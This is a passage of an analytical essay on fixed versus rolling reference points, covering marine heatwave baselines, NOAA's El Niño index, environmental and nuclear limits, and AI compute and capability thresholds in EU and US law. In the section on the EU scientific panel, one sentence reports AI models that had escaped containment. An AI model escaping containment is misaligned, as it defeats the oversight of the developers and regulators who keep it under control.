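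Smith and colleagues report that heatwaves harm foundation species, which provide habitat for others, in more places each year. In 2022 Alaska's Bering Sea snow crab fishery, worth $150 million, closed for the first time because of marine heatwaves. A rising count of heatwaves fits this growing damage better than a flat count does. But the trend doesn't show whether short heatwaves or the underlying warming caused most of the damage, the distinction Amaya and colleagues wanted to make. Researchers may also find more damage partly because they now look for it more often.

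The strongest reason to keep a fixed reference is that many species adapt slowly. A rolling reference reflects the danger to a species well only if the species adapts about as fast as the reference moves. Smith and colleagues say that adaptation can take from a few generations to hundreds, and a generation lasts hours for some microbes but decades for whales.

They give the example of a species whose heat tolerance rises by 0.01°C a decade. If the sea warms by 0.2°C a decade, after 50 years it is 1.0°C warmer but the species can tolerate only 0.05°C more, so its safety margin has shrunk by 0.95°C. Yet the sea would be only 0.31°C warmer than its average over the previous 30 years, the same as at the start.

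A fixed reference exaggerates the danger to a species that adapts within a few years. It can also become outdated if different species move in, because they may be better suited to warm water. In that case a rolling reference is more useful to people managing the current ecosystem. But the ecosystem may seem to have adapted only because its most sensitive species have died out.

### Attempts to fix both methods

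Adding higher categories can delay saturation. In 2018 Hobday and colleagues defined categories of more severe heatwaves using multiples of the distance between the average and the original threshold. With that distance doubled, as in the third column of the table, only 6 percent of days qualify after 1°C of warming, but 67 percent do after 3°C. NOAA's coral reef programme likewise added three alert levels for unprecedented heat.

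Rolling references also have technical problems. Smith and colleagues simulated a sea that warmed by 3°C over 200 years, slowly at first and then faster. The share of days above the 90th percentile of the previous 30 years rose from about 15 percent in 1931 to 20 percent in 2100. The share was always above 10 percent because the previous 30 years were cooler, and it rose because the warming accelerated. If temperatures also became more variable, the number of heatwave days barely changed, although the heatwaves became more intense. Researchers also can't use a rolling reference to classify the first 30 years of data, so an analysis of satellite records that begin in 1982 can't start until 2012.

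Another method is to estimate the warming trend and subtract it before counting heatwaves. In the simulation, this kept the share at 10 percent as long as variability stayed the same. But subtracting a straight line from accelerating warming produced false changes in the number of heatwaves, and with real data nobody knows the exact trend.

### NOAA's El Niño index

El Niño is a natural warming of the tropical Pacific that affects weather around the world, and La Niña is the corresponding cooling. NOAA traditionally tracked them with the Oceanic Niño Index, which compares three months of sea temperature in the central Pacific with a 30-year average. Values at least 0.5°C above or below average count as El Niño or La Niña if they last for five overlapping three-month periods. With a fixed reference period, the El Niño label would also eventually apply all the time. The University of Miami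 notes that if forecasters still used 1851–1880, we would be in "a perpetual El Niño".

NOAA's Climate Prediction Center dealt with this by giving each five-year block its own 30-year reference period, roughly centred on the block. Values for 1956–1960, for example, were compared with 1941–1970. This works well for past decades, but the data needed to centre a reference period on the latest years don't exist yet, so those years are compared with an earlier period, when the ocean was cooler.

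Updating the reference periods can also change how past seasons are classified. Gujarat Weather's *A Historical El Niño (2019-2020) Created by a Climatology Update* (2026), from a site for weather enthusiasts, reports that the January 2026 update reclassified the winter of 2019–20 as an El Niño. The following month NOAA changed its method, and that winter no longer counted as one.

Since 1 February 2026, NOAA's official measure has been the Relative Oceanic Niño Index. The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026) explains the calculation:

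relative index = k × (Pacific anomaly − tropical anomaly)

An anomaly is a difference from the 30-year average. The tropical anomaly covers all tropical oceans, and k rescales the result so that it varies about as much as the old index.

Suppose the central Pacific is 2.0°C above its average and the tropics as a whole are 0.5°C above theirs, a difference of 1.5°C. If NOAA adopts a newer reference period that is 0.2°C warmer everywhere, the anomalies fall to 1.8°C and 0.3°C, but the difference does not change. An index based on this difference therefore leaves out warming that all the tropical oceans share, much as a marginal risk analysis leaves out the risk that other AI developers already pose.

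NOAA uses the new index because El Niño's effects on rainfall depend on how warm the central Pacific is compared with the rest of the tropics. The National Weather Service's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) gives the strength of the 2023–24 El Niño as 1.5°C on the new index and 2.1°C on the old one.

The choice of index can affect preparations for bad weather. The winter of 2025–26 was neutral on the old index but a La Niña on the new one. La Niña often brings dry winters to the southern United States, and *New NOAA El Niño Southern Oscillation Index Supports Drought Early Warning* (2026) says it was a primary driver of that winter's drought there. The old index would have given planners less reason to expect it. *Is ENSO running a fever, or is it global warming?* describes a similar problem for organisations that use El Niño as an early warning that people may need humanitarian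 aid. If the index includes global warming, they may prepare too much or too little for unusual rainy seasons.

The El Niño of 2026 shows how far the two indices can differ. According to Meteored's *Super El Niño já é o mais intenso da história dos registros* (2026), it reached 2.73°C on the old index between September and November, breaking the 2015–16 record of 2.59°C. It had not yet broken the relative index's record of 2.40°C, set in 1982–83. The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA’s index* (2026) put the relative value for August to October at 1.97°C, slightly below the 2.07°C at the same point in 1997. Someone forecasting rain should use the relative index, but a biologist studying a Pacific reef also needs the full temperature, because heat harms corals whatever its cause.

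### Matching the reference to the decision

These cases support the general rule that a rolling reference period is better for planning for current conditions and a fixed one is better for measuring total change. A farmer deciding what to plant next spring is better off with the 1991–2020 normal than with the 1961–1990 one. A government checking its progress towards the Paris goals needs the 1850–1900 baseline.

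Some planning decisions still need an older reference period because they involve things designed for an earlier climate. If engineers designed a drain in 1990 using rainfall from 1961–1990, comparing today's storms with that period helps to show whether the drain is still large enough. Smith and colleagues cite a similar recommendation to judge drought's effects on farming against the period for which the farming system was designed. They add that small changes in the definition of drought could greatly affect how much governments pay in relief.

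Publishing both comparisons is usually easy. Converting an average temperature from one reference period to another takes a single subtraction. Recounting heatwaves means going through the daily records again, which is more work but manageable. WMO already asks countries to calculate both kinds of normal, and NOAA still updates its old El Niño index. Smith and colleagues suggest giving decision-makers results from several references so that they can plan for both the best and the worst case.

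Reporting the actual difference also avoids saturation. The sea may eventually be above its 1982–2011 threshold every day, but a report that it is 2.4°C above the average for those years will still be informative.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about which measure should be called a "marine heatwave", since using the name for both would confuse people. Smith's co-authors include Amaya and one other author of the 2023 proposal, as well as researchers who prefer a fixed reference. They couldn't settle the naming question, but they agreed that scientists should choose a reference to suit their research question and state which one they used.

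## Whether fixed reference points keep judgments steady

A fixed reference lets scientists calculate how much the climate has changed, but it steadies people's judgments only if they use it. Few experiments test this directly. The closest compare two ways of showing people the same warming.

### Frozen lakes and winter temperatures

In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues told 799 Americans about Townsville, a fictional town where people skate on the lake in winter. Some saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. Others saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen over completely in each of those years. The researchers made 18 pairs of graphs and matched the correlations within each pair so that the trends over time were equally strong.

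The researchers then repeated the experiment with the histories of five real lakes. After excluding people who failed an attention check or barely looked at the graph, they had 766 participants in the first experiment and 235 in the second. All ratings were on a scale from 1 to 10.

| What people rated | Fictional town: temperature graph | Fictional town: lake graph | Real lakes: temperature graph | Real lakes: lake graph |
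|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact of climate change | 6.6 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| Change in temperature | 6.6 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 8.0 |
| Change in how often the lake freezes | 6.4 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 8.0 |

The differences in perceived impact are moderate, at about 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations. Oddly, people who saw only the lake graph perceived a larger temperature change than people who saw the temperatures.

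A replication with 440 people found the same effect. It also appeared when the researchers drew a trend line through the temperatures, so a failure to notice the warming doesn't fully explain it. The five real lakes had the strongest trends among 20 candidates, which may have made the effect larger for them than it would be for a typical lake. But in the fictional town, the effect appeared for both weak and strong trends.

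### An illusion of sudden change

Liu and colleagues think people react more to the lake graph because they see a sudden shift in it. In a further experiment with 392 participants, 73 percent of those who saw a lake graph said it contained a marked break from the usual pattern, compared with 56 percent of those who saw a temperature graph. People who reported a break also rated the impact of climate change higher (7.65 compared with 6.7). Neither kind of graph contained a break, because the researchers had generated both from steady trends.

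Suppose a lake freezes in 18 of the first 20 winters and in 4 of the last 20. People looking at the record see a point where "usually freezes" turns into "usually doesn't". Winter temperatures vary by several degrees from year to year, so a small rise in their average is easy to miss. Liu and colleagues built a statistical model that estimates the most likely date of a break, and its estimates were also more concentrated on particular dates for the lake data than for the temperatures. When they set the temperature variability in the model below its real level, the estimated breaks in the temperatures became sharper too. However, the model as they describe it assumes that a break exists and estimates only its date, so it can't show that the change was gradual.

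Emotion may explain part of the effect, since losing ice skating is sadder than two degrees of warming. In a test with 200 people, the researchers relabelled the same lake graphs "above 29°F" and "below 29°F". The emotional labels made a difference only when the trend was unclear.

The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), says the method doesn't select data misleadingly, because both datasets reflect equivalent trends. That is fair, but the lake graph still led more people to a false belief about how the change happened. A higher rating is not necessarily more accurate, and nobody can say what the correct rating for Townsville would be.

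The experiments also provide less evidence about fixed references than they seem to. Freezing is a fixed threshold, but both groups saw all 80 years, so both could compare the present with the 1940s. The experiments therefore tested how to display a long record, not whether people with a fixed reference judge differently from people whose reference keeps moving.

These results also don't show that the effect lasts or changes what anyone does. Participants spent about two minutes on the task and made no decision about policy or money. Liu and colleagues ask whether people would be slower to get used to a lake that had stopped freezing, and leave the question to future research. There is reason to doubt that they would, because once the lake never freezes, its graph stays the same however much warmer the winters get. Marine heatwaves have the same saturation problem.

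### Old photographs and records

If people's baselines shift because they never saw earlier conditions, showing them those conditions is an obvious remedy. Several organisations have tried it:

- In the 1970s, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) commissioned Documerica, a nationwide collection of photographs. According to ACOEL (2025), the American College of Environmental Lawyers, one purpose was to create a "visual baseline" for judging the agency's own efforts.
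- Australian scientists who wanted to restore lost shellfish reefs began by compiling what people knew about the reefs' past. *Turning a lost reef ecosystem into a national restoration program* credits historical photographs, maps and stories with helping to build public support and make restoration legitimate as government policy.

The reef programme won national backing, but it had no comparison group, so we can't tell how much the history contributed. According to *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions*, nobody has yet quantified how much growing knowledge of the past has reduced shifting baseline syndrome.

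Some evidence links beliefs about the past to support for conservation. *Shifted Baselines Reduce Willingness to Pay for Conservation* (2018) states this finding in its title. But caring about the sea may lead people both to learn more about its past and to be willing to pay more to protect it. To show that old records make people willing to pay more, researchers would have to give the records to a randomly chosen group and ask everyone again months later.

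Better information may not be enough. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, interviewed 42 people and surveyed 1,018 in a new district of Harbin, China, and checked their beliefs against official records. People who got their environmental information from media such as television tended to be less accurate. Direct contact with nature mostly didn't help, though people who took a real interest in nature or spent longer on each visit understood more. The researchers warn that remedies are hard to design while little is known about the psychology of these mistakes.

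Harbin also shows that people's judgment of a recovery depends on which past year they compare it with. The local river had 79 species of fish in the 1970s, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The 2020 count is nearly double the 2000 count, but still about a fifth below that of the 1970s. A reference point fixed at 2000 won't shift, but people who use it may stop asking for the other 15 species to be restored. Gilchrist, Glentworth and Thornhill (2025) make a similar complaint about Britain's national parks in *Recovering what?*, arguing that the institutional frameworks that established the parks may now hold back nature's recovery.

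Good records may also explain the null result among UK reserve managers in *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome*, but the study had only 44 participants and didn't test this explanation.

### A limit on each change and a limit on the total

Regulators can also write a fixed reference into a rule, so that it works even if nobody remembers the past. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), better known as Regulatory Guide 1.174, addresses almost exactly the problem of small steps. It applies when the operator of an American nuclear plant proposes a change to the plant's design or operation that needs the regulator's approval.

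The guide's main measure is core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per reactor per year that seriously damage the reactor's core. Operators estimate it with a model of everything they think could go wrong. What the regulator will consider depends on how much a change would raise this figure:

| Increase per reactor year | What the regulator does |
|---|---|
| Less than 1 in a million | Considers the change even if nobody has calculated the plant's total |
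| 1 to 10 in a million | Considers it only if the operator can reasonably show that the total is below 100 in a million |
| More than 10 in a million | Would not normally consider it |

A second set of limits, ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a lot of radioactive material early, before people nearby can be protected.

Suppose a plant makes ten changes that each add 0.9 in a million to its risk. Each one passes as very small, but together they add 9 in a million. If the operator had asked for the whole increase at once, it would have had to show that the plant's total risk was low enough. After twelve such changes, the increase is 10.8 in a million, more than the regulator would normally consider in one step.

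The first column of the table can't prevent this, because the guide uses a rolling reference, measuring each increase from the plant as it is now, with earlier changes included. The guide therefore adds other protections. The risk model should include the effects of past changes, and the operator must list any that the model leaves out, with the risk each one added. If a plant gets close to the limits, the operator should also describe the cumulative effect of its previous changes and the trend in its total risk. An operator that bundles related changes into one request has to test their combined effect against the limits.

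The fixed reference is the total of 100 in a million, which leaves a safe plant plenty of room to become less safe. A plant that starts at 20 in a million could make 88 changes that each add 0.9 and reach 99.2, about five times its original risk, without passing the limit. Such an increase is not necessarily upward drift, since the guide says the benefits should be in proportion to any increase in risk. But the guide sets no maximum for the cumulative increase.

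Even the total is not a strict limit. For very small changes, the guide says only that if a plant's total seems considerably above 100 in a million, the focus should be on reducing it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also describes the boundaries as indicative and lets operators justify their changes in other ways.

The accident record is too short to show whether the guide has kept plants safe. The first version came out in 1998, and the United States has had roughly 100 reactors since then. If each had a core damage frequency of 100 in a million a year, the chance of no core damage accident in 28 years would be 76 percent. If the frequency were twice as high, the chance would still be 57 percent. Calculated risks are more informative, but they can fall when engineers improve either the plant or the model.

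### Air pollution increments

The US Clean Air Act's national standards set the highest pollution level allowed anywhere. On their own, they would let clean places get steadily dirtier until they only just complied. In 1977 Congress therefore added a programme called Prevention of Significant Deterioration, which limits the cumulative increase in pollution in areas that already meet the standards.

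For several pollutants, the first complete application for a major new source in an area sets a baseline date. The pollution level at that time becomes the baseline, and the law allows only a limited increase above it, called an increment. For fine particles, the yearly average may rise by up to 4 micrograms per cubic metre in most places and by up to 1 in large national parks and wilderness areas.

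Suppose the baseline in an ordinary area is 4 micrograms. Four new factories that each add 1 microgram use up the whole allowed increment. A fifth can get a permit only if somebody, perhaps one of the first four, cuts pollution to make room. A rule that judged each factory by how much it added to the current level would have let in the fifth and many more after it.

The baseline includes pollution from small sources that arrived before the first big application, so an area can get somewhat dirtier before regulators start counting the increase. Regulators mostly use computer models to work out how much of the increment is left, because monitor readings don't show which factory a particle came from.

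American air has become much cleaner since the programme began. Sulphur dioxide concentrations, for example, have fallen by more than 90 percent since 1980. Most of the improvement probably has other causes, including a separate programme against acid rain and the decline of coal. Isolating the effect of the increments would require comparing areas that had nearly used theirs up with similar areas that had plenty left.

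### Radiation limits that became stricter

Safety limits can tighten even as people get used to a technology. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, a body of experts whose advice most countries follow, lowered its recommended radiation limit for workers several times in the twentieth century. The yearly limit was very roughly 500 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) in 1934 and 150 in 1950. It was 50 by the end of the 1950s, and in 1990 it became 20, averaged over five years.

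Much of this change came from new evidence. The early limits rested on the assumption that small doses did no harm. Later research suggested that radiation could cause genetic damage and leukaemia, and long-term studies of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors showed that it caused more cancer than experts had thought.

But the commission can tighten a dose limit without accepting less risk. In 1977 it put the chance of fatal cancer at about 1.25 percent per sievert (1,000 millisieverts), so a year at the limit of 50 millisieverts carried a risk of about 0.06 percent. By 1990 its estimate for workers had risen to 4 percent per sievert, so a year at the new limit of 20 millisieverts carried an estimated risk of 0.08 percent, if anything slightly higher than before.

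If the commission had left the limit at 50, the estimated risk would have risen to 0.2 percent, and the commission would have knowingly accepted three times as much risk as before. So when evidence about a hazard changes, the limit has to change too if the accepted risk is to stay the same.

The lower limits are also only part of the reason workers are safer. Average doses in the nuclear industry fell from about 4 millisieverts a year in the late 1970s to about 1 in the early 2000s, both far below the limits of the time. Employers also had to keep doses as low as they reasonably could, and this duty probably protected the typical worker more than the limits did. The United States kept its limit at 50 millisieverts a year after the 1990 recommendation.

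### How fixed references fail

People can move a fixed reference when it becomes inconvenient, and the danger is greater when nobody plans to move it back. In March 2011, days after the accident at the Fukushima nuclear plant, Japan raised its dose limit for emergency workers from 100 to 250 millisieverts because the work could not go on otherwise. The increase was probably justified, since controlling the reactors had an enormous benefit and the government restored the old limit for most workers that December.

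Goals can also slip for reasons that sound sensible. *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* found that damaged ecosystems often failed to recover completely, and suggests that goals may need to be more realistic. Many restoration ecologists have called for a move away from historical targets. In the paper's dataset, 79 percent of the measurements used a present-day site for comparison. An undisturbed site nearby may well be a fairer standard than past conditions that can't return, but if the whole region has declined, that site has too.

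A fixed reference can also mislead when the measurements compared with it stop reflecting the actual risk. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory because their software recognised the test. On the road, some of them emitted up to 40 times the limit. The standard had not been relaxed, but passing the test was no longer a good guide to the pollution people were breathing. Core damage frequency could mislead without any deception if the model omits a kind of accident that no engineer has thought of.

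Finally, people can get used to breaching a fixed limit. NASA's launch constraint on the shuttle's damaged seals stayed in force for months while a manager waived it before each flight. Routine breaches can also change the limit itself. American traffic engineers have traditionally set many speed limits near the speed that 85 percent of drivers stay below. If most people drive a little over a limit of 50 miles an hour, a new survey may support raising it to 55, and if they then drive a little over 55, the next survey may support 60.

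The consequences of exceeding a fixed limit probably matter. A factory that would exceed the air pollution increment doesn't get its permit unless pollution falls elsewhere, whereas a signature was enough to waive the shuttle constraint.

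## Fixed and revised thresholds in AI law

A limit in a statute is harder to waive than a shuttle launch constraint, but its meaning can change even if the number stays the same. Several AI laws set their limits in training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer who crosses one of these limits takes on extra duties, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and reporting serious incidents, but the model is not banned.

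Training compute is only a rough guide to danger, but lawmakers use it because larger training runs generally produce more capable models and developers can estimate the compute before they start. Outsiders can in principle check the figure, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators still rely on developers' reports, which they have no independent technical way to verify.

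### The thresholds and who can change them

| Law | Threshold | How the number can change |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | The European Commission can amend it by delegated act. |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature can amend it. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. |
| New York's RAISE Act, in effect from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | The legislature can amend it. |

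Illinois has also taken up the subject in SB 315. California and New York impose their heaviest duties only on developers with annual revenues above $500 million, so a smaller company can cross the compute threshold without being subject to every duty.

In the EU, regulators presume that a model above the threshold has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. A provider can contest this, but Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the provider bears the burden of proof and that the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. According to Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a panel of outside scientists can issue an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions.

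A delegated act is a change the Commission can make without a new law, although the European Parliament or the member states can block it. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, but sets no timetable or formula.

The United States briefly had federal thresholds. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 (2023) required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. The AI Diffusion Framework, an export rule from the last days of the Biden administration, used the same number to decide which models to control. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best openly available one, so its effective threshold could have risen without anyone amending it. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework.

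### The same number, a more capable model

Suppose algorithms become three times more efficient each year, so developers need only a third as much compute for the same performance. After three years, a training run just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would match one that once needed 27 times as much compute (3³), or about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP. The largest 2023 model in the database of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. On these assumptions, a developer in late 2026 could stay below the threshold while building a model that would have needed about five times Gemini Ultra's compute in 2023.

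The rate of improvement is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent interval of 5 to 14 months. Over three years, that interval implies a 6-fold to almost 150-fold improvement. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue that most of the measured gain appears only in large models and that small ones improved much more slowly. Both studies measured how well models predict text, and a dangerous skill such as hacking could improve at a different rate.

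Developers can also make a model more capable without adding to its official training compute. One way is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget left out the cost of training its teacher. Another way is to let a finished model work on a problem for longer, which uses no training compute.

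Meanwhile, the largest training runs have been growing roughly four to five times a year over the past decade. How to update a threshold therefore depends on what it is meant to keep steady. The table shows where a threshold of 10^25 should be after three years if efficiency triples and the largest run quadruples each year.

| What stays the same | Threshold after three years |
|---|---|
| The number in the law | 10^25 FLOP |
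| The capability of the best exempt model | 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP |
| The ratio to the largest training run | 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP |

The last two answers differ by a factor of more than 1,700. The lower one is close to 10^23 FLOP, the level at which the Commission begins to treat a model as general-purpose under its guidelines. If regulators kept lowering the threshold to hold capability constant, they would soon have to treat nearly every general-purpose model as a systemic risk.

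The AI Act is ambiguous about how its threshold should change over time. It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard moves as those models improve. But it also sets a fixed numerical threshold, and its reasons for amending that number include better algorithms, which could justify lowering it. The text can therefore support either raising or lowering the threshold.

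### How many models will cross the line?

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models developers would release above various compute thresholds. They used data on 296 models from 2017 to 2023 in Epoch's database to estimate how developers divide their compute between large and small models. They assumed that the total compute used for AI would grow by a factor of about 4.1 each year, and that 30 to 40 percent of it would go into training models for release.

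| Threshold | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, new models each year | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The number of models near the frontier stays steady because of how developers divide compute among models of different sizes. In the historical data, models ten times larger together received roughly 8 to 13 times as much compute. If the figure were exactly ten, the larger models would use up the extra compute through their size alone, and each tenfold range of model sizes would contain about the same number of models.

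Suppose 15 models appear each year in every tenfold range of training compute, and the largest training run is ten times the legal threshold. Then 15 new models exceed the threshold that year. If the largest run quadruples each year, the next year it is 40 times the threshold, or 1.6 tenfold steps above it, and about 24 new models exceed the threshold. The year after that, about 33 do. Both the total and the number of new models above the threshold rise each year, as Kumar and Manning forecast, while the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at 15.

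Epoch estimated that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and that two exceeded 10^26. To reach the forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, developers would have to release about 36 more a year above the lower threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to cross that threshold in the coming months. This is consistent with the forecast but is only a weak test of it. Many developers no longer publish their training compute, so Epoch has to estimate it, and errors are most likely to put a model on the wrong side of the threshold when its compute is close to it.

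The set of models in the forecast also differs slightly from the set that EU regulators will supervise. Epoch's database includes only notable models, which tends to lower the count. But the Act doesn't apply to models available only outside the EU, and Kumar and Manning were unsure whether image and video generators would count. Companies that modify someone else's model could add to the total. The growth rate also depends partly on judgment, because Kumar and Manning gave one estimate (3.4 times a year) three times the weight of another (6.3 times a year).

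### Thresholds that follow the frontier

A frontier-connected threshold applies to every model within a set distance of the largest training run so far, such as a factor of ten. The main advantage of this rolling reference is a predictable workload for regulators. The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, had about 40 people in its AI safety unit in autumn 2026, according to a *New York Times* report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Supervising 165 models would mean about four models per person. Providers do most of the testing, and many of the models would be closely related, but the burden would still grow every year under a fixed threshold.

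The disadvantage of a rising threshold is that the absolute capability of exempt models can increase without limit. At the growth rates assumed above, the best exempt model after three years would match one that at the start needed about 1,700 times as much compute as the original threshold. With a fixed threshold, it would match one that needed 27 times as much.

A single company could also free rivals from regulation by training a larger model. Suppose the largest run so far is 10^27 FLOP and five other companies have models at 3 × 10^26. The threshold is a tenth of the largest run, or 10^26, so the rules apply to all six. If one company then completes a run of 10^28, the threshold rises to 10^27 and the five smaller models are no longer covered, although they are as dangerous as before.

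Developers would also find it harder to know in advance which rules apply under a frontier-connected threshold. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that developers notify regulators when they commit resources to pretraining. At that point a developer can calculate whether its model will cross a fixed threshold, but for a frontier-connected one it would have to guess how large its competitors' runs will be by the time it finishes.

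Even so, a rolling threshold could track the danger fairly well if society's defences improve as fast as the models do. A model that finds flaws in software is less useful to criminals once software companies have used a better model to fix the same flaws. But a model that can help someone make a dangerous virus doesn't become safer because a stronger model exists, unless vaccines and disease surveillance have improved too. Similarly, a rolling reference for marine heatwaves suits only the species that adapt quickly.

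### The European argument over raising the threshold

*EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold. The Commission planned to brief member states in September and preferred to handle the matter by delegated act rather than through its wider effort to simplify digital rules.

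The study by Erben and colleagues, published in October 2025, proposed a system for adjusting the threshold, with regular reviews and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Ansari reports that it also recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. By April 2026, the Commission had still not committed to an update.

The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed the rules for high-risk systems and changed Articles 50 and 56, but did not change Article 51, which sets the threshold for general-purpose models. When the Commission gained the power to investigate and fine providers of these models on 2 August 2026, the threshold was still at the level negotiators had chosen in 2023.

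There is no sign of a delegated act since then. The Commission appointed its scientific panel in June, and the panel's tasks include advising on how to classify models. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the discussions on 23 November, which covered evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, but it doesn't mention the compute threshold. The panel may have had more urgent work, since it had also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment.

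Whether a rise to 10^26 FLOP would be upward drift depends on the reasons for it. Relief for European companies is a benefit that could justify some additional risk if somebody estimated both. A higher threshold might also improve safety if it let 40 people concentrate on the most dangerous models. But if efficiency triples each year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in late 2026 does what would have taken 2.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 2023, or 54 times Gemini Ultra's compute. Lawmakers in 2023 chose a threshold that covered Gemini Ultra, and they would presumably have refused to exempt a much stronger model.

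They also knew less than regulators do now. People have used models about as capable as Gemini Ultra for three years without a catastrophe, which is some evidence that such models need less supervision. More capable models have shorter records, so this argument for exempting them is weaker. The Commission could support a higher threshold with test results for the models it would exempt. Without those results, a rise to 10^26 would be hard to distinguish from drift.

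A lower threshold would not necessarily have helped with the attack on Hugging Face either, the most serious incident of 2026. According to Uuk's summary of the *New York Times* report, it was unclear whether the Act covered the attack, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Such an exemption can leave a gap in supervision wherever regulators set the threshold.

### Who sets the capability thresholds?

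Compute thresholds only select models for closer attention. Companies use capability thresholds, such as whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, to decide whether it is safe enough to release. European and American law largely let companies set these capability thresholds themselves.

The EU's main instrument is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. Signatories must write a safety framework that divides each systemic risk into measurable tiers, based largely on what a model can do, and explain which levels they consider acceptable. They must reassess the framework at least once a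 year and record how and why they changed it.

Each set of tiers must include at least one that the model has not yet reached. This prevents a company from running out of warnings, much as the extra categories for severe marine heatwaves delay saturation. A company whose model reaches the top tier must therefore add a higher one. If the company then raises its release limit to the new tier, the rule has made drift easier. The rule's protection depends on whether someone challenges the company's explanation for the new limit.

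According to *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* (2026), the AI Office told signatories in July 2026 that they could rely on marginal-risk clauses, one way of loosening the limits, only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. The office also said that data on how people use a model after release can inform the assessment of its risks. Such data could reveal a growing danger even if the model stays the same.

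The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities: oversight, ownership of each risk, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These requirements could counter the structural secrecy that Barkett and colleagues describe, but they govern who makes decisions about risk and let each company set the level of risk it accepts.

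Formal technical standards could eventually reduce companies' discretion, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) notes that the Commission had not yet requested any for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to publish its assessment of whether codes of practice are adequate. This gives outsiders a regular chance to object to the system, though not necessarily to a particular company's limit.

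California's SB 53 similarly requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, and to review it at least once a year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days. New York's law follows California's on most of these points.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These thresholds don't change as the technology develops, but the law sets no maximum probability for such an incident. A company could go from accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance to accepting a 1 in 1,000 chance under the same definition.

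Governments had once planned to do more. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define when severe risks become intolerable, and 27 countries and the EU said they would also work on such thresholds. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, recommend involving people outside the companies and leaving a margin of safety for errors in the estimates.

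They also recommend comparing a new model with an appropriate "base case" to decide whether it adds minimal or substantial risk. A base case that moves with each release has the same weakness as the 5 percent rule discussed earlier. The base case should be fixed to a date, as in Anthropic's suggestion to imagine a world with only the AI models of 2023.

### How to revise a threshold without drifting

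Casper and colleagues recommend that regulators revisit thresholds regularly, for example every three or six months. Frequent reviews would keep thresholds current, but they also create more opportunities to raise them gradually. If a regulator raises a threshold by 78 percent in each of four reviews, the total increase is about tenfold. Each review should therefore compare the proposed threshold with the original as well as the current one.

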